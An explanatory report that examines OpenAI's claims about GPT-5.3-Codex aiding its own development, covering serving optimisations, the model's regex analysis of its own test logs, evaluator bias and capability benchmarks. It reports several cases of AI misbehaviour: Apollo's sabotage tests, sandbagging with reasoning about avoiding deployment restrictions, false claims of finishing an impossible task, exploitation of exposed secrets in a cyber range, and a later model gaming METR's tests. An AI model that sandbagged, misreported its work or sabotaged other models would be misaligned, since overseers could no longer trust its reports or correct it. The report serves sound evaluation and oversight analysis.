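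A surge can also make caching less effective, so each request may take more work to process. OpenAI keeps the saved states on individual machines, and its routing software has to balance sending a request to the machine that already has the conversation against spreading the load evenly. If that machine is too busy, the request goes to another one, which must process the prompt from the beginning. Newly started copies have no saved states to use.

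In the Every interview, Sottiaux said that traffic jumped almost as soon as a Codex advertisement aired during the Super Bowl, a few days after the release, and that the company's systems were "under heavy load". He did not say whether Codex helped to manage the load. OpenAI's statement about scaling can't refer to that evening, because the company published it on 5 February, the day of the release. OpenAI wrote that the model was "continuing to help the team throughout the launch", but at that point the launch can have included only the preparations and the first few hours.

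As with the other tasks, the wording doesn't make clear how much control the model had. It may have acted alone, advised an engineer or written a script. It may also have acted within limits, for instance if OpenAI let it add or remove copies but never go below a fixed minimum.

Other evidence of how OpenAI works makes it unlikely that the model acted alone. In a 2025 collection of staff anecdotes, OpenAI quotes an engineer who, when on call, pastes the record of a crash into Codex and asks where the login code is. Codex finds the files and the engineer does the rest. Engineering Leadership reported that people were also on call for the Codex service itself, and a month before the launch Sottiaux still considered safe on-call agents an unsolved problem. Another reason for doubt is that cloud software has long been able to add machines when a queue gets too long, using a simple rule that works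 faster and more predictably than a language model. A model would be more useful for handling things the rule can't take into account, such as an advertisement due on Sunday afternoon, or for improving the rule.

### What GPT-5.6 Sol did for serving

OpenAI's later accounts of such work are much more specific about what the model did. *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) describes how Codex improved the way requests are divided among a chip's computing cores. The software had always split the work into a fixed number of chunks, which was inefficient for some mixtures of large and small requests. Codex analysed several weeks of traffic and wrote an algorithm for dividing the work, which other software then applied. The new algorithm made token generation more than 20 per cent faster.

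On 29 July, OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's largest GPT-5.6 model, had helped to improve nearly every part of the system that serves it. For load balancing, the model analysed live traffic, found imbalances that engineers had overlooked, tested new ways of routing requests and kept adjusting the rules. OpenAI wrote that better load balancing "dramatically" reduced the cost of serving its models, but gave no number.

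Kernels are the programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a GPU. Chips often sit idle waiting for data from memory, so a kernel can be slow even when the arithmetic is fast. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 Sol to write kernels in two programming languages, Triton and Gluon. The model looked for calculations that could be done in advance, skipped or run in parallel, and rewrote the production kernels "autonomously". OpenAI reported that this and the model's other kernel work cut the total cost of serving by 20 per cent. If cost is proportional to the hardware in use, the same chips can then handle 25 per cent more work.

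GPT-5.6 Sol also worked on speculative decoding. A large model normally produces one token per pass, and each pass takes a lot of computation. In speculative decoding, a small draft model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the draft model proposes four tokens and the first three are right, the large model keeps those three and supplies the fourth itself. This produces four tokens with one pass of the large model and a small amount of computation by the draft model. The more often the draft model is right, the fewer passes the large model needs.

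The model designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the structure and size of its own draft model. It then started the draft model's training, monitored it and intervened by itself when hardware failed or the training became unstable. This work made token generation more than 15 per cent more efficient. OpenAI never claimed that Codex had this much control over the training of GPT-5.3-Codex, where the model "proposed fixes". A draft model is small, so a mistake in training it is far less serious than a mistake in training the main model.

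OpenAI gave more detail in the July post than in February's three sentences. It named the model, said which parts of the work the model did autonomously and reported results. But some of the earlier weaknesses remain, as OpenAI did not say how many of the model's kernels failed, how much work people put into checking them or what engineers could have achieved with an older model. We also should not use the July results to explain the 25 per cent faster service that OpenAI announced when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, because it did not credit that model with the improvement.

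People also continued to direct the work. OpenAI's engineers told ByteByteGo that Codex wrote much of the new version of the API that serves Codex, which let a couple of engineers finish in months a rewrite that would have taken years. The inference team still chose where to look for savings, and said it had regretted every decision to concentrate on one favourite technique, because it then neglected the others.

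### Why the weights stay the same

All these changes make a model cheaper or faster to run without training it further. The serving software affects only how the hardware carries out the calculation that the weights define. With caching, the server reuses numbers it has already calculated. Routing only affects which machine does the calculation, and a better kernel does the same arithmetic with less waiting. Speculative decoding involves training, but only of the draft model. Since the large model rejects wrong guesses, the quality of the output doesn't change. These savings may free chips for research on the next model, but they don't make the current one better at programming.

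Problems with the kernels or hardware that run a model can make its results worse. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so doing the same sums in a different order can give slightly different results, and a faulty kernel could give very different ones. OpenAI therefore invested in checking tools such as FpSan, which helps engineers verify the kernels that GPT-5.6 Sol writes. During the October 2025 investigation, the Codex team ran the same evaluations on each type of machine in its fleet. Some of the older machines produced slightly worse results, and the team took them out of service.

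## How did the model analyse its own test results, and can such an analysis be trusted?

A researcher and a data scientist at OpenAI used GPT-5.3-Codex to study the records of its own alpha testing. Mistakes in this kind of analysis are easy to miss, because nothing stops working if Codex miscounts how often users were pleased. Debugging mistakes are easier to notice. If Codex attributes a low cache hit rate to the wrong piece of software, the rate stays low and the engineers keep looking.

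### The two alpha-testing cases

The researcher wanted to know how much more work GPT-5.3-Codex got done per turn, from a user's request to the agent's closing message. According to OpenAI, the model came up with "several simple regex classifiers", or text-matching rules, to estimate how often the agent asked for clarification, how often users responded positively or negatively, and how much progress the agent made on the task. The model ran them over all the session logs and wrote a report with its conclusion.

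The post then says that people building with Codex were happier, because the agent understood their intent better and made more progress per turn with fewer clarifying questions. OpenAI doesn't give a source for this finding, but it reads like a summary of the report. If so, a favourable statement about GPT-5.3-Codex in its launch announcement came from the model itself.

The alpha-testing data was full of "unusual and counter-intuitive results" that puzzled the data scientist. OpenAI attributed them to the new model being so different from its predecessor, but gave no examples. One possible example is that users sent fewer messages because each turn achieved more, which would look like falling interest on a dashboard designed for older models. The data scientist and GPT-5.3-Codex built new data pipelines (programs that collect raw records and prepare them for analysis) and made richer charts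 than the standard dashboards allowed. They then analysed the results, and Codex summarised thousands of data points in under three minutes.

The data scientist worked alongside the model and could look at charts, so they had several chances to notice a mistake. In the researcher's case, the model decided how to count, did the counting and drew the conclusion.

### How a regex classifier can invent a trend

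A regex (regular expression) is a pattern that a program looks for in text, and a regex classifier sorts pieces of text by whether they match. To find clarifying questions, it might flag every turn in which the agent writes "do you want", "would you like" or "could you clarify". This would catch "Do you want me to update the tests too?" but miss "Before I go on, Postgres or SQLite?" It would also wrongly flag a turn in which the agent reports adding the text "Would you like a receipt?" to a shop's checkout page.

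Despite such errors, regexes are popular because they are fast and anyone can inspect the rule. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* describes a similar classifier in leaked code from Claude Code, the coding agent of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. It appears to look for phrases such as "this sucks" in what users type. Alex Kim, a developer who analysed the leak, said that a regex costs practically nothing to run, while having a language model read every message would be expensive. Kim thought the classifier was meant to track whether frustration rises or falls between releases, which is similar to the comparison OpenAI's researcher wanted.

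Suppose an old model asks a clarifying question in 10 per cent of turns. The pattern catches 70 per cent of these questions and wrongly flags 5 per cent of other turns. The new model asks just as often but words its questions differently, so the pattern catches only half of them.

| Per 1,000 turns | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Turns with a clarifying question | 100 | 100 |
| Questions caught | 70 | 50 |
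| Other turns wrongly flagged | 45 | 45 |
| Total flagged | 115 | 95 |
| Reported rate | 11.5% | 9.5% |

The report would show that clarifying questions had fallen by about a sixth, even though only the wording had changed. The error could also go the other way if GPT-5.3-Codex wrote patterns that suited its own phrasing. Those patterns would catch more of its questions than of the old model's, making the new model look worse.

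A hand-labelled sample would expose the problem. People would read, say, 1,000 random turns from each model and mark the clarifying questions, without knowing which model wrote each turn or which turns the pattern had flagged. They would find about 100 questions in each sample, give or take 20, of which the pattern would have caught about 70 for the old model and 50 for the new one. At 15 seconds a turn, the labelling would take one person about a day. A much smaller sample would not be enough, because 100 turns from each model would contain only about ten questions, and the difference between catching seven and catching five could easily be chance.

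It also isn't enough to check the turns that the pattern flagged, because the questions it missed are all among the others. Nor can the researcher label only the old model's turns and use the result to correct both rates. The correction is:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

For the old model, this gives (11.5 − 5) ÷ (70 − 5), or the correct 10 per cent. Using the old catch rate for the new model gives (9.5 − 5) ÷ (70 − 5), or 6.9 per cent, so the correction exaggerates a fall that did not happen. Using the new model's own catch rate of 50 per cent gives 10 per cent again.

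Real patterns can do much worse than this one. In *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback*, Groen, Dalpiaz and colleagues (2025) created roughly 240 patterns to sort app reviews by topic. After a round of corrections, 87 per cent of the matches were right. When the researchers compared the patterns with hand-labelled sentences, those for reliability were right 97 per cent of the time but found only half of the relevant sentences. The patterns for compatibility and portability found just 6 per cent.

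Patterns work better on a narrower task. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of how coding agents handle ambiguous instructions, used keyword rules to decide whether an agent had asked for a particular missing detail. The rules matched a language model's judgement on 96.5 per cent of 200 turns. They missed five valid questions, mostly because the wording was unusual, such as "data hygiene" for missing values. OpenAI's classifier had a harder task because it had to recognise clarifying questions on any subject.

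Labelled data would also have let GPT-5.3-Codex improve its own patterns. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave coding agents 80 hand-labelled tutoring sessions and had them refine the instructions for a language model that classified the students' behaviour. One agent added a rule that requests containing "prove" came from students who wanted to understand. Checking against the labels immediately showed that this made the results worse, because the rule also covered "prove 2+2=4 for me". The best sets of instructions, one of them written by Codex, scored 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the human labels and 0 is chance. But the best agent scored only 0.78 on sessions held back from the tuning, so a classifier needs to be checked on examples that weren't used to design it.

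Even with an accurate classifier, the report is right only if the rest of the code works, the count measures what the researcher cares about, and the model hasn't biased the analysis towards the answer it predicted.

### Is the code correct?

The data scientist had to work out whether the results were counter-intuitive because the model was different or because something had gone wrong in collecting the data. For example, a script might count the user's questions as the agent's, or a new data pipeline might silently drop every session that ran past midnight. Either fault alone could produce such results. One way to check is to follow a few sessions by hand from the raw log to the finished chart.

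Agents do make coding mistakes, though bugs may be the smallest worry here because coding is GPT-5.3-Codex's speciality. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports on 4,946 complete data analyses by AI agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, checked the transcripts and rejected a third of the analyses, for faults such as invented results or answering a different question from the one set. Some agents had been told to hunt for a particular result, but even among those with neutral instructions, it rejected 23 per cent. The lowest rate for any of the four models with neutral instructions was 5 per cent, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was judging its own work and may have been too lenient. None of the four models was OpenAI's.

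Working code can also lead to a wrong inference. *Fisher-R1* (2026) reports that agents make subtle errors even on well-defined statistical tests. With session logs, an easy error is to treat every turn as independent evidence. If 50 testers produce 10,000 turns, a few talkative testers can shift the average a lot, and the result is far less certain than it would be with 10,000 independent turns.

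### Is the measure valid?

OpenAI presents fewer clarifying questions as a sign that the agent understood people better, but an agent that guesses also asks fewer questions. The prompt OpenAI recommends in *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, a guide for developers, instructs the model not to end its turn with clarifications "unless truly blocked". OpenAI first wrote this prompt for an earlier model, so it may not explain any difference between the two models. But it does show that a developer can reduce the number of questions with one sentence, without improving the model's understanding. OpenAI also notes in the guide that more clarification may be desirable in actual use.

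Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) views clarifying questions more positively. It calls a model's ability to recognise its own uncertainty and act on it an important safety property, and says Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so the number of questions depends on what people are working on. If the alpha testers gave GPT-5.3-Codex easier tasks than people had given the old model, it would have asked fewer questions for that reason alone.

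The result also depends on what counts as a clarifying question. When Anthropic examined why Claude Code stopped, it found that 35 per cent of stops were to offer a choice between approaches, while 13 per cent were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. An analyst could reasonably count either kind of stop, or both, as clarifying questions.

Measuring progress is harder still. A classifier that searches the agent's messages for phrases such as "tests pass" measures what the agent reports rather than what it has done. OpenAI's guide says that progress updates became "more communicative" with GPT-5.3-Codex. A model that writes more about its work would use such phrases more often, even if it did the same amount of work. OpenAI did not say which text its progress classifier searched.

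Counting per turn can also mislead. If the old model finishes a job in ten turns and asks one question, its rate is 10 per cent. If a new model also asks one question but needs only five turns, its rate is 20 per cent, even though its user answers no more questions. This effect would have made GPT-5.3-Codex look worse, so a real improvement could be larger than the classifiers showed.

### Does the analyst favour a result?

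GPT-5.3-Codex was comparing itself with an older model, and there is evidence that language models judge their own work too kindly. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models judge whether pieces of code, including their own, would pass certain tests. Running the tests gave the right answer, so the researchers could calculate a ratio for each judge:

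self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that it wrongly passes ÷ share of unrelated models' failures that it wrongly passes

An unbiased judge has a ratio of 1. Most of the models had ratios between 0.8 and 2.3, but GPT-5's was 20, even though 97 per cent of its verdicts were correct. On a test of following simple instructions, GPT-5's ratio was about 1.5, and the difference from 1 could have been due to chance.

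A high ratio doesn't prove favouritism, because a model that overlooks a special case when it writes a program will probably overlook it again when it judges the program. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing a judge's own wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model. On average, the judges chose the substitute nearly as often as their own answer. The researchers also repeated earlier experiments and concluded that uncertainty on hard questions accounted for 89.6 per cent of the self-preference they measured. About half of the results remained statistically significant, so a smaller bias seems to be real. The judges were mostly older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

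Telling a model whose work it is judging can change the score it gives. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.5, score sets of ideas for a story. Without labels, the models' preference for their own sets disappeared once the researchers controlled for quality and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. The researchers then labelled each set, sometimes falsely, as either "your own selection" or the work of another language model. Sets labelled as the judge's own averaged 4.9 on a seven-point scale, and those labelled as another model's averaged 4.5, regardless of who had made them.

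It is uncertain whether GPT-5.3-Codex would have treated the newer model's logs as its own. OpenAI's recommended prompt describes the model as "Codex, based on GPT-5", which would fit its predecessor just as well. A researcher could remove most of the doubt by labelling the two sets of logs A and B.

More importantly, the judges in these studies gave scores directly, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex wrote rules that a program then applied to every log in the same way. A preference could still influence which phrases the model included in its rules, which comparisons it reported and how it worded the conclusion. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes how the choice of model or prompt in automated labelling can create a false finding before any statistical analysis begins, and the choice of regex patterns could do the same.

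Experiments with agents that write their own analysis code are therefore more relevant. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) gave agents opposing beliefs, for example about whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told all of them to analyse the same data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. In the first round the two sides got nearly the same results. Their results diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and diverged further when they chose what to report. Codex with GPT-5.4 showed a similar gap.

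A reader would have struggled to detect this from the reports. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of 160 analyses, and most of the human experts who checked a sample of 40 passed 31 of them. If GPT-5.3-Codex tried several sets of patterns before settling on one, the researcher would need to see the discarded sets too. Choosing the patterns before running them on the new model's logs would be safer still.

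OpenAI is not known to have given GPT-5.3-Codex a belief to defend, but agents also bring their own expectations to an analysis. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four agents medical data in which an exposure caused cancer. The data were the same every time, but Yang described the exposure as alcohol in some runs and as COVID-19 vaccination in others. One flawed method of analysis hid most of the harm. Claude Opus 4.8 based its answer on that method in 6 per cent of the alcohol runs and 66 per cent of the vaccine runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never did so, but in another task it found more election manipulation when Yang labelled the data Venezuelan rather than American.

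GPT-5.3-Codex was not in the study, and GPT-5.6 Sol's consistency may be newer. Launch announcements nearly always describe new versions of products as better, so a model trained on such text may well predict improvement. The researcher's question, at least as OpenAI paraphrased it, also assumed that the new model was doing "additional work".

### What OpenAI did not publish

OpenAI published neither the classifiers nor any measure of their accuracy. It also gave no figures for the gains, so the post's wording would fit a fall in clarifying questions from, say, 10 per cent of turns to 9 as well as a fall to 2. It did not say how many people or sessions the logs covered, what instructions the researcher gave, or whether anyone compared the model's counts with a hand-labelled sample. The benchmark scores in the same post come from formal evaluations, so they don't depend on this analysis.

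A rough count is a sensible way to answer an internal question quickly, especially if the researcher knows its limits and can look at the logs, but readers of the launch post saw only the conclusion.

Anthropic's study, published two weeks later, had the same conflict of interest, because Claude classified the use of Anthropic's own products. But Anthropic published its classification prompts and described what it found when people checked some of the results. When Claude labelled an agent's action as having no human involvement, the label was nearly always right, but it sometimes labelled actions as having human involvement when they had none. Readers can therefore treat the finding that 73 per cent of actions appeared to have a human in the loop as an upper limit. They can't tell whether the count behind OpenAI's claim that users were happier is likely to be too high or too low.

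## What did tests show about its ability to do AI research work?

OpenAI published GPT-5.3-Codex's test results on 5 February 2026, the same day it credited the model with helping to debug its own training. In one test, models have to explain faults that had delayed OpenAI's research, and GPT-5.3-Codex failed about 94 per cent of the time. OpenAI concluded that the model did not reach the level of AI self-improvement that the company calls High.

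### What the High threshold means

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for tracking capabilities that could cause severe harm and deciding what safeguards they need. It covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For self-improvement, OpenAI treats the High capability level as equivalent to "a performant mid-career research engineer". Such an engineer writes code for experiments, but also works out what to try next and keeps a project going for months. A model could therefore be useful to every engineer at OpenAI without reaching High.

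Based on two tests, Monorepo-Bench and OpenAI-Proof Q&A, OpenAI said it could rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High in self-improvement. It was less certain about cybersecurity, where it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High but treated it as High because it could not rule that out.

Seven weeks earlier, OpenAI had run GPT-5.2-Codex on four tests. These included PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate recent AI research papers from scratch, and MLE-Bench, a set of machine learning competitions. GPT-5.2-Codex achieved the best PaperBench result of any OpenAI model up to then. OpenAI published no results for GPT-5.3-Codex on these two tests, the only ones of the four in which an agent has to build a whole project rather than make one change or explain one fault. In the next model's system card, OpenAI blamed infrastructure problems for the missing MLE-Bench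 score.

### Monorepo-Bench

People write the descriptions, hidden tests and any hints for the code changes in Monorepo-Bench. OpenAI says GPT-5.3-Codex performed close to GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.2 Thinking on the benchmark. The vendor OwnYourAI reports a score of 56 per cent in its summary of the system card. That score is probably right, because the summary's figure of 6 per cent for OpenAI-Proof Q&A matches one OpenAI later published.

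The test covers the part of an engineer's job that begins after someone has decided what to change and written it down. It may also have been poor at distinguishing strong models. By the time OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it considered Monorepo-Bench close to saturated, meaning the best models were near the highest score they could get. That maximum can be well below 100 per cent if some tasks have faulty tests or unclear descriptions, and two models near it will get similar scores even if one is better.

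### OpenAI-Proof Q&A

OpenAI-Proof Q&A is much closer to the work described in the launch post. It consists of 20 problems from OpenAI's own research and engineering, such as unexpected drops in performance, strange training metrics and subtle bugs. The model gets the code and the records of the run, and must identify and explain the cause. Each problem had delayed a major project by at least a day and taken a team more than a day to solve, and some had influenced the outcome of large training runs.

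GPT-5.3-Codex scored "slightly lower than GPT-5.2-Codex". OpenAI later published the exact scores, which were 8.33 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex (in the GPT-5.4 Thinking system card) and 5.8 per cent for GPT-5.3-Codex (in the GPT-5.5 system card).

With only 20 problems, each one is worth 5 points. If a model has a true success rate of 10 per cent and gets one attempt at each problem, the standard error, which measures how far the score typically strays by chance, is:

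standard error = √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.067, or about 7 points

Such a model would solve none of the problems about 12 per cent of the time and four or more about 13 per cent of the time, so it could score 0 per cent on one run and 20 per cent on another.

The published scores are not multiples of 5, so OpenAI presumably averaged several attempts at each problem. Six attempts per problem would fit both scores, with 10 successes out of 120 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 7 out of 120 for GPT-5.3-Codex. If all the problems were equally hard, the gap of 2.5 points would be smaller than its standard error of about 3.3 points. If one or two easy problems produced all the successes, there would be less random variation between attempts, but the ranking of the two models would depend on those problems.

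We therefore can't conclude that GPT-5.3-Codex was worse than its predecessor at this kind of diagnosis, and we have no sign that it was better. The test does show that both models failed on most of the problems, because a model that could solve half of them would get two or fewer right in only about one of every 5,000 passes.

When OpenAI later reviewed the test, it found that some of the 20 problems could not be solved under test conditions, perhaps because a crucial log was missing. OpenAI did not say how many. If half were impossible, GPT-5.3-Codex would have solved about 12 per cent of the rest, which is still low.

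### Where GPT-5.3-Codex was better than its predecessor

The benchmarks in the launch post also gave mixed results. The model barely improved on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether a model can make working changes to real software projects. Neowin's *OpenAI debuts GPT-5.3-Codex* reported 56.8 per cent for the new model, 56.4 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex and 55.6 per cent for GPT-5.2. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work through a command line, the score rose from 64.0 to 77.3 per cent. OpenAI also reported that the model was much better at using a visual desktop, though it still scored below humans, who score about 72 per cent. On GDPval, which covers knowledge work in 44 occupations, the model only matched GPT-5.2.

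GPT-5.3-Codex also passed 12 of the 15 scenarios in OpenAI's Cyber Range, which require a long series of steps in a simulated network. GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8. OpenAI wrote that the newer model coped better with unreliable connections and incomplete information. In two scenarios it found an unintended route because a logging service in OpenAI's test setup exposed secrets. Finding an overlooked fault in someone else's infrastructure is also useful in debugging, although here the model exploited the fault rather than reporting it.

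These gains fit the launch post's account better than the results of the two self-improvement tests do. Monitoring a training run or tracing a caching fault takes many commands, each depending on the result of the last. A model that had become better at this could have helped OpenAI's engineers more, even if it was no better at writing a single code change.

An independent measure showed no such jump. METR, a research nonprofit, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. The first reported figure for GPT-5.3-Codex was about 6.5 hours, level with GPT-5.2. This estimate is rough, and it depends heavily on a handful of results because few of the tasks are long enough that the best models fail them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the tasks behind the original measure mostly took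 people eight hours or less, and even the expanded set was nearly saturated when METR added GPT-5.3-Codex. Around that time, METR also published a correction to an error in its statistical model.

A model with a time horizon of 6.5 hours also fails half of the tasks of that length, even though they have clear goals and automatic scoring, so the figure doesn't mean that the model can replace an engineer for most of a working day. METR also reported that many code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, an older benchmark related to SWE-Bench Pro, would not be good enough to merge into the project. The same may be true of changes that pass the hidden tests in Monorepo-Bench.

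### Apollo's sabotage tests

Apollo Research found the clearest gain in machine learning skill in a test of sabotage. Apollo told the model to compromise another AI model by training it further, for example to make that other model deliberately underperform. It let the model make ten attempts at each task and kept the best score. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 0.88 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex also did substantially better than human machine learning practitioners.

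Training another model to behave differently is a small piece of AI research work, even when the purpose is sabotage, so the result suggests that GPT-5.3-Codex had become better at such work. But these were short engineering tasks in a sandbox, and Apollo had explicitly told the model what to do. The tests did not show whether the model could hide the sabotage or succeed under realistic monitoring. Apollo concluded only that developers should be less confident in any safety argument that relies on a model being unable to do harm.

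Apollo found little sign that the model would act this way unprompted. It covertly deceived users or developers about as rarely as GPT-5 and GPT-5.2-Codex did. But in a later comparison, which OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.5 system card, Apollo gave models an impossible programming task, and GPT-5.3-Codex falsely said it had completed the task in 10 per cent of cases. This matters when OpenAI uses the model in its own development, because an engineer who relies on an agent to fix a training run has to check that it did.

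The table compares GPT-5.3-Codex with its immediate predecessor on the tests described so far.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Monorepo-Bench | Similar | About 56% |
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | 8.33% | 5.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 56.4% | 56.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 64.0% | 77.3% |
| Cyber Range (at least one success in 16 trials) | 53% | 80% |
| Apollo's sabotage tasks (best of 10 attempts) | 0.66 | 0.88 |

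### How later models scored

Of OpenAI's next two models, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored below GPT-5.2-Codex on OpenAI-Proof Q&A, and GPT-5.5 scored below GPT-5.3-Codex. Both did slightly better than earlier models on Monorepo-Bench, and OpenAI rated both below its High capability threshold.

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also introduced the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation. It contains 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments that each took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. It also includes six tasks in which the model has to discover, without being told what to look for, that a trained model is misbehaving or that a training environment is faulty. GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5 per cent, not significantly better than GPT-5.4 Thinking. It was less reliable on the bugs that had taken people longest to fix.

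With GPT-5.6, OpenAI dropped both tests it had used for GPT-5.3-Codex. It kept the debugging evaluation and added four that are closer to doing research from start to finish. In KernelGen 1P, the agent writes fast kernels for OpenAI's own hardware. MLE-Bench Revised has 72 machine learning problems, many from 2025 and 2026.

The other two new tests involve training language models. In NanoGPT, the agent gets one GPU and tries to train a small model to a set standard as quickly as possible. The score is the share of the original training time that it saves:

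score = (baseline time − new time) ÷ baseline time

If the baseline takes ten minutes and the agent's version takes four, the score is 0.6. The best human solution scores 0.72, training about 3.6 times as fast as the baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol did substantially better than GPT-5.5, but OpenAI noted that tuning such a small run doesn't show that a model could design and operate a full-scale one.

In PostTrainBench Lite, the agent has five hours and one GPU to improve an existing model. It chooses the training data, the method and the settings, so the test covers some of the design decisions that OpenAI never credited to Codex in the GPT-5.3-Codex run. The score measures how far the agent closes the gap between the untrained starting model and a version that its developer has already trained to follow instructions:

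score = (agent's model − starting model) ÷ (instruction-trained model − starting model)

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 here too, but it often relied on a few familiar strategies. When models had more time to reason, they sometimes focused so narrowly on the test that their results got worse.

METR also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model exploited bugs in the test environment or broke the rules of the task so often that METR did not consider its time horizon estimate reliable. Using other evidence, METR judged that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible. OpenAI classified the whole GPT-5.6 family as below High for self-improvement, and its *GPT-5.6 August Updates* gives the same classification for revised versions of two of the models.

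GPT-6 Astra came next and scored 78.05 per cent on research debugging, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). OpenAI still placed it below High for self-improvement, although it was the company's first model to reach Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity.

| Model | OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Research debugging | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
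| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8.33% | Not reported | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5.8% | Not reported | Below High |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Below 8.33% | Close to GPT-5.5 | Below High |
| GPT-5.5 | Below 5.8% | 50.5% | Below High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Retired | Above GPT-5.5 | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | Retired | 78.05% | Below High |

### Can the launch claim and the scores both be right?

The results for GPT-5.5 are the best evidence that a model can score low on OpenAI-Proof Q&A and still be useful for ordinary debugging. GPT-5.5 almost always failed OpenAI-Proof Q&A, yet it scored about 50 per cent on the debugging evaluation, which also uses real faults from OpenAI's research. The scores probably differ because of how hard the problems are and how OpenAI scored the answers. OpenAI did not publish a debugging score for GPT-5.3-Codex, but the next model in line, GPT-5.4 Thinking, did about as well as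 GPT-5.5 on that evaluation.

People also help a model in ways that a test doesn't allow. Irregular, the security firm that tested GPT-5.3-Codex, found that the model often stopped early to give up or ask for a hint, although its instructions forbade this. Irregular restarted it, whereas a researcher at OpenAI could have given it a hint. A researcher can also reject a bad idea and ask for another. This may be why the sabotage and Cyber Range scores, which reward the best of many attempts, are a better guide to supervised work than a test that counts every failure.

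Even a wrong answer can save time. Suppose a fault in a training run has six possible causes, all equally likely, and each takes a researcher two hours to check. Checking them in random order would take seven hours on average. An agent correctly rules out four of them in a few minutes, then picks the wrong one of the remaining two. The researcher checks that one first and finds the cause after four hours. The agent would get no credit on OpenAI-Proof Q&A, but it has saved the researcher three hours. If it had wrongly ruled out the real cause, the researcher could have lost a day.

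Much of the work described in the launch post was also easier than the problems in the test. Building a chart or searching logs for a known pattern doesn't require the judgement of a mid-career engineer, while OpenAI chose the 20 test problems because they had taken its staff a day or more to solve. Routine faults are much more common in a training run than faults that difficult.

The small size of the tests explains less. GPT-5.3-Codex could have been somewhat better than GPT-5.2-Codex at diagnosing hard faults without the scores showing it, but if it had been able to solve most of them, the scores would have shown that.

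Another possibility is that the model underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo found that GPT-5.3-Codex did this on some questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned avoiding restrictions on its deployment. But OpenAI did not report sandbagging on the self-improvement tests, and GPT-5.5's later results make it an unlikely explanation. GPT-5.5 scored even lower on OpenAI-Proof Q&A, though it was the first OpenAI model that did not sandbag on any of Apollo's tasks of this type. It did, however, often seem to recognise that it was being tested.

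That leaves the possibility that OpenAI exaggerated. The scores are consistent with its statement that early versions helped to debug training, because people can get useful help from a model that fails most hard problems. But the scores make it harder to believe that much better research ability made GPT-5.3-Codex the first model to be instrumental in its own creation. It did about as well as GPT-5.2-Codex on both tests OpenAI used to measure this ability, and OpenAI never made the same claim for that model. The gains in command-line work may have made a practical difference. OpenAI's researchers had also just begun to use the Codex app for everything, so they may have been getting more out of models that were only slightly better.

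## How much faster did it make OpenAI's work?

OpenAI said Codex had brought "powerful acceleration" to its research, engineering and product teams, but neither the company nor Altman gave a figure for it.

A useful figure would compare how long a defined task, such as finding the cause of a stalled training run, takes with and without the model. It would include the time people spend checking the model's findings and repairing its mistakes. For example, a fault might once have taken an engineer three hours to diagnose. If Codex now suggests a cause in ten minutes and the engineer needs another fifty to confirm it, diagnosis is three times as fast. Leaving out the engineer's time would make it look eighteen times as fast.

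The closest measure OpenAI had published was Huet's figure that engineers who used Codex merged about 70 per cent more pull requests (proposed code changes). VentureBeat's *The most important OpenAI announcement you probably missed at DevDay 2025* reported that OpenAI had already given the same number in October 2025, four months before GPT-5.3-Codex came out. Pull requests are also a poor unit of work, since an engineer can split one change into three. And if OpenAI compared users with non-users, its comparison group was the unusual 8 per cent of technical staff who did not use Codex.

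### Which tasks to count

The size of a speed-up also depends on whether we count the tasks people did before they had AI or the ones they do now. A note by METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work.

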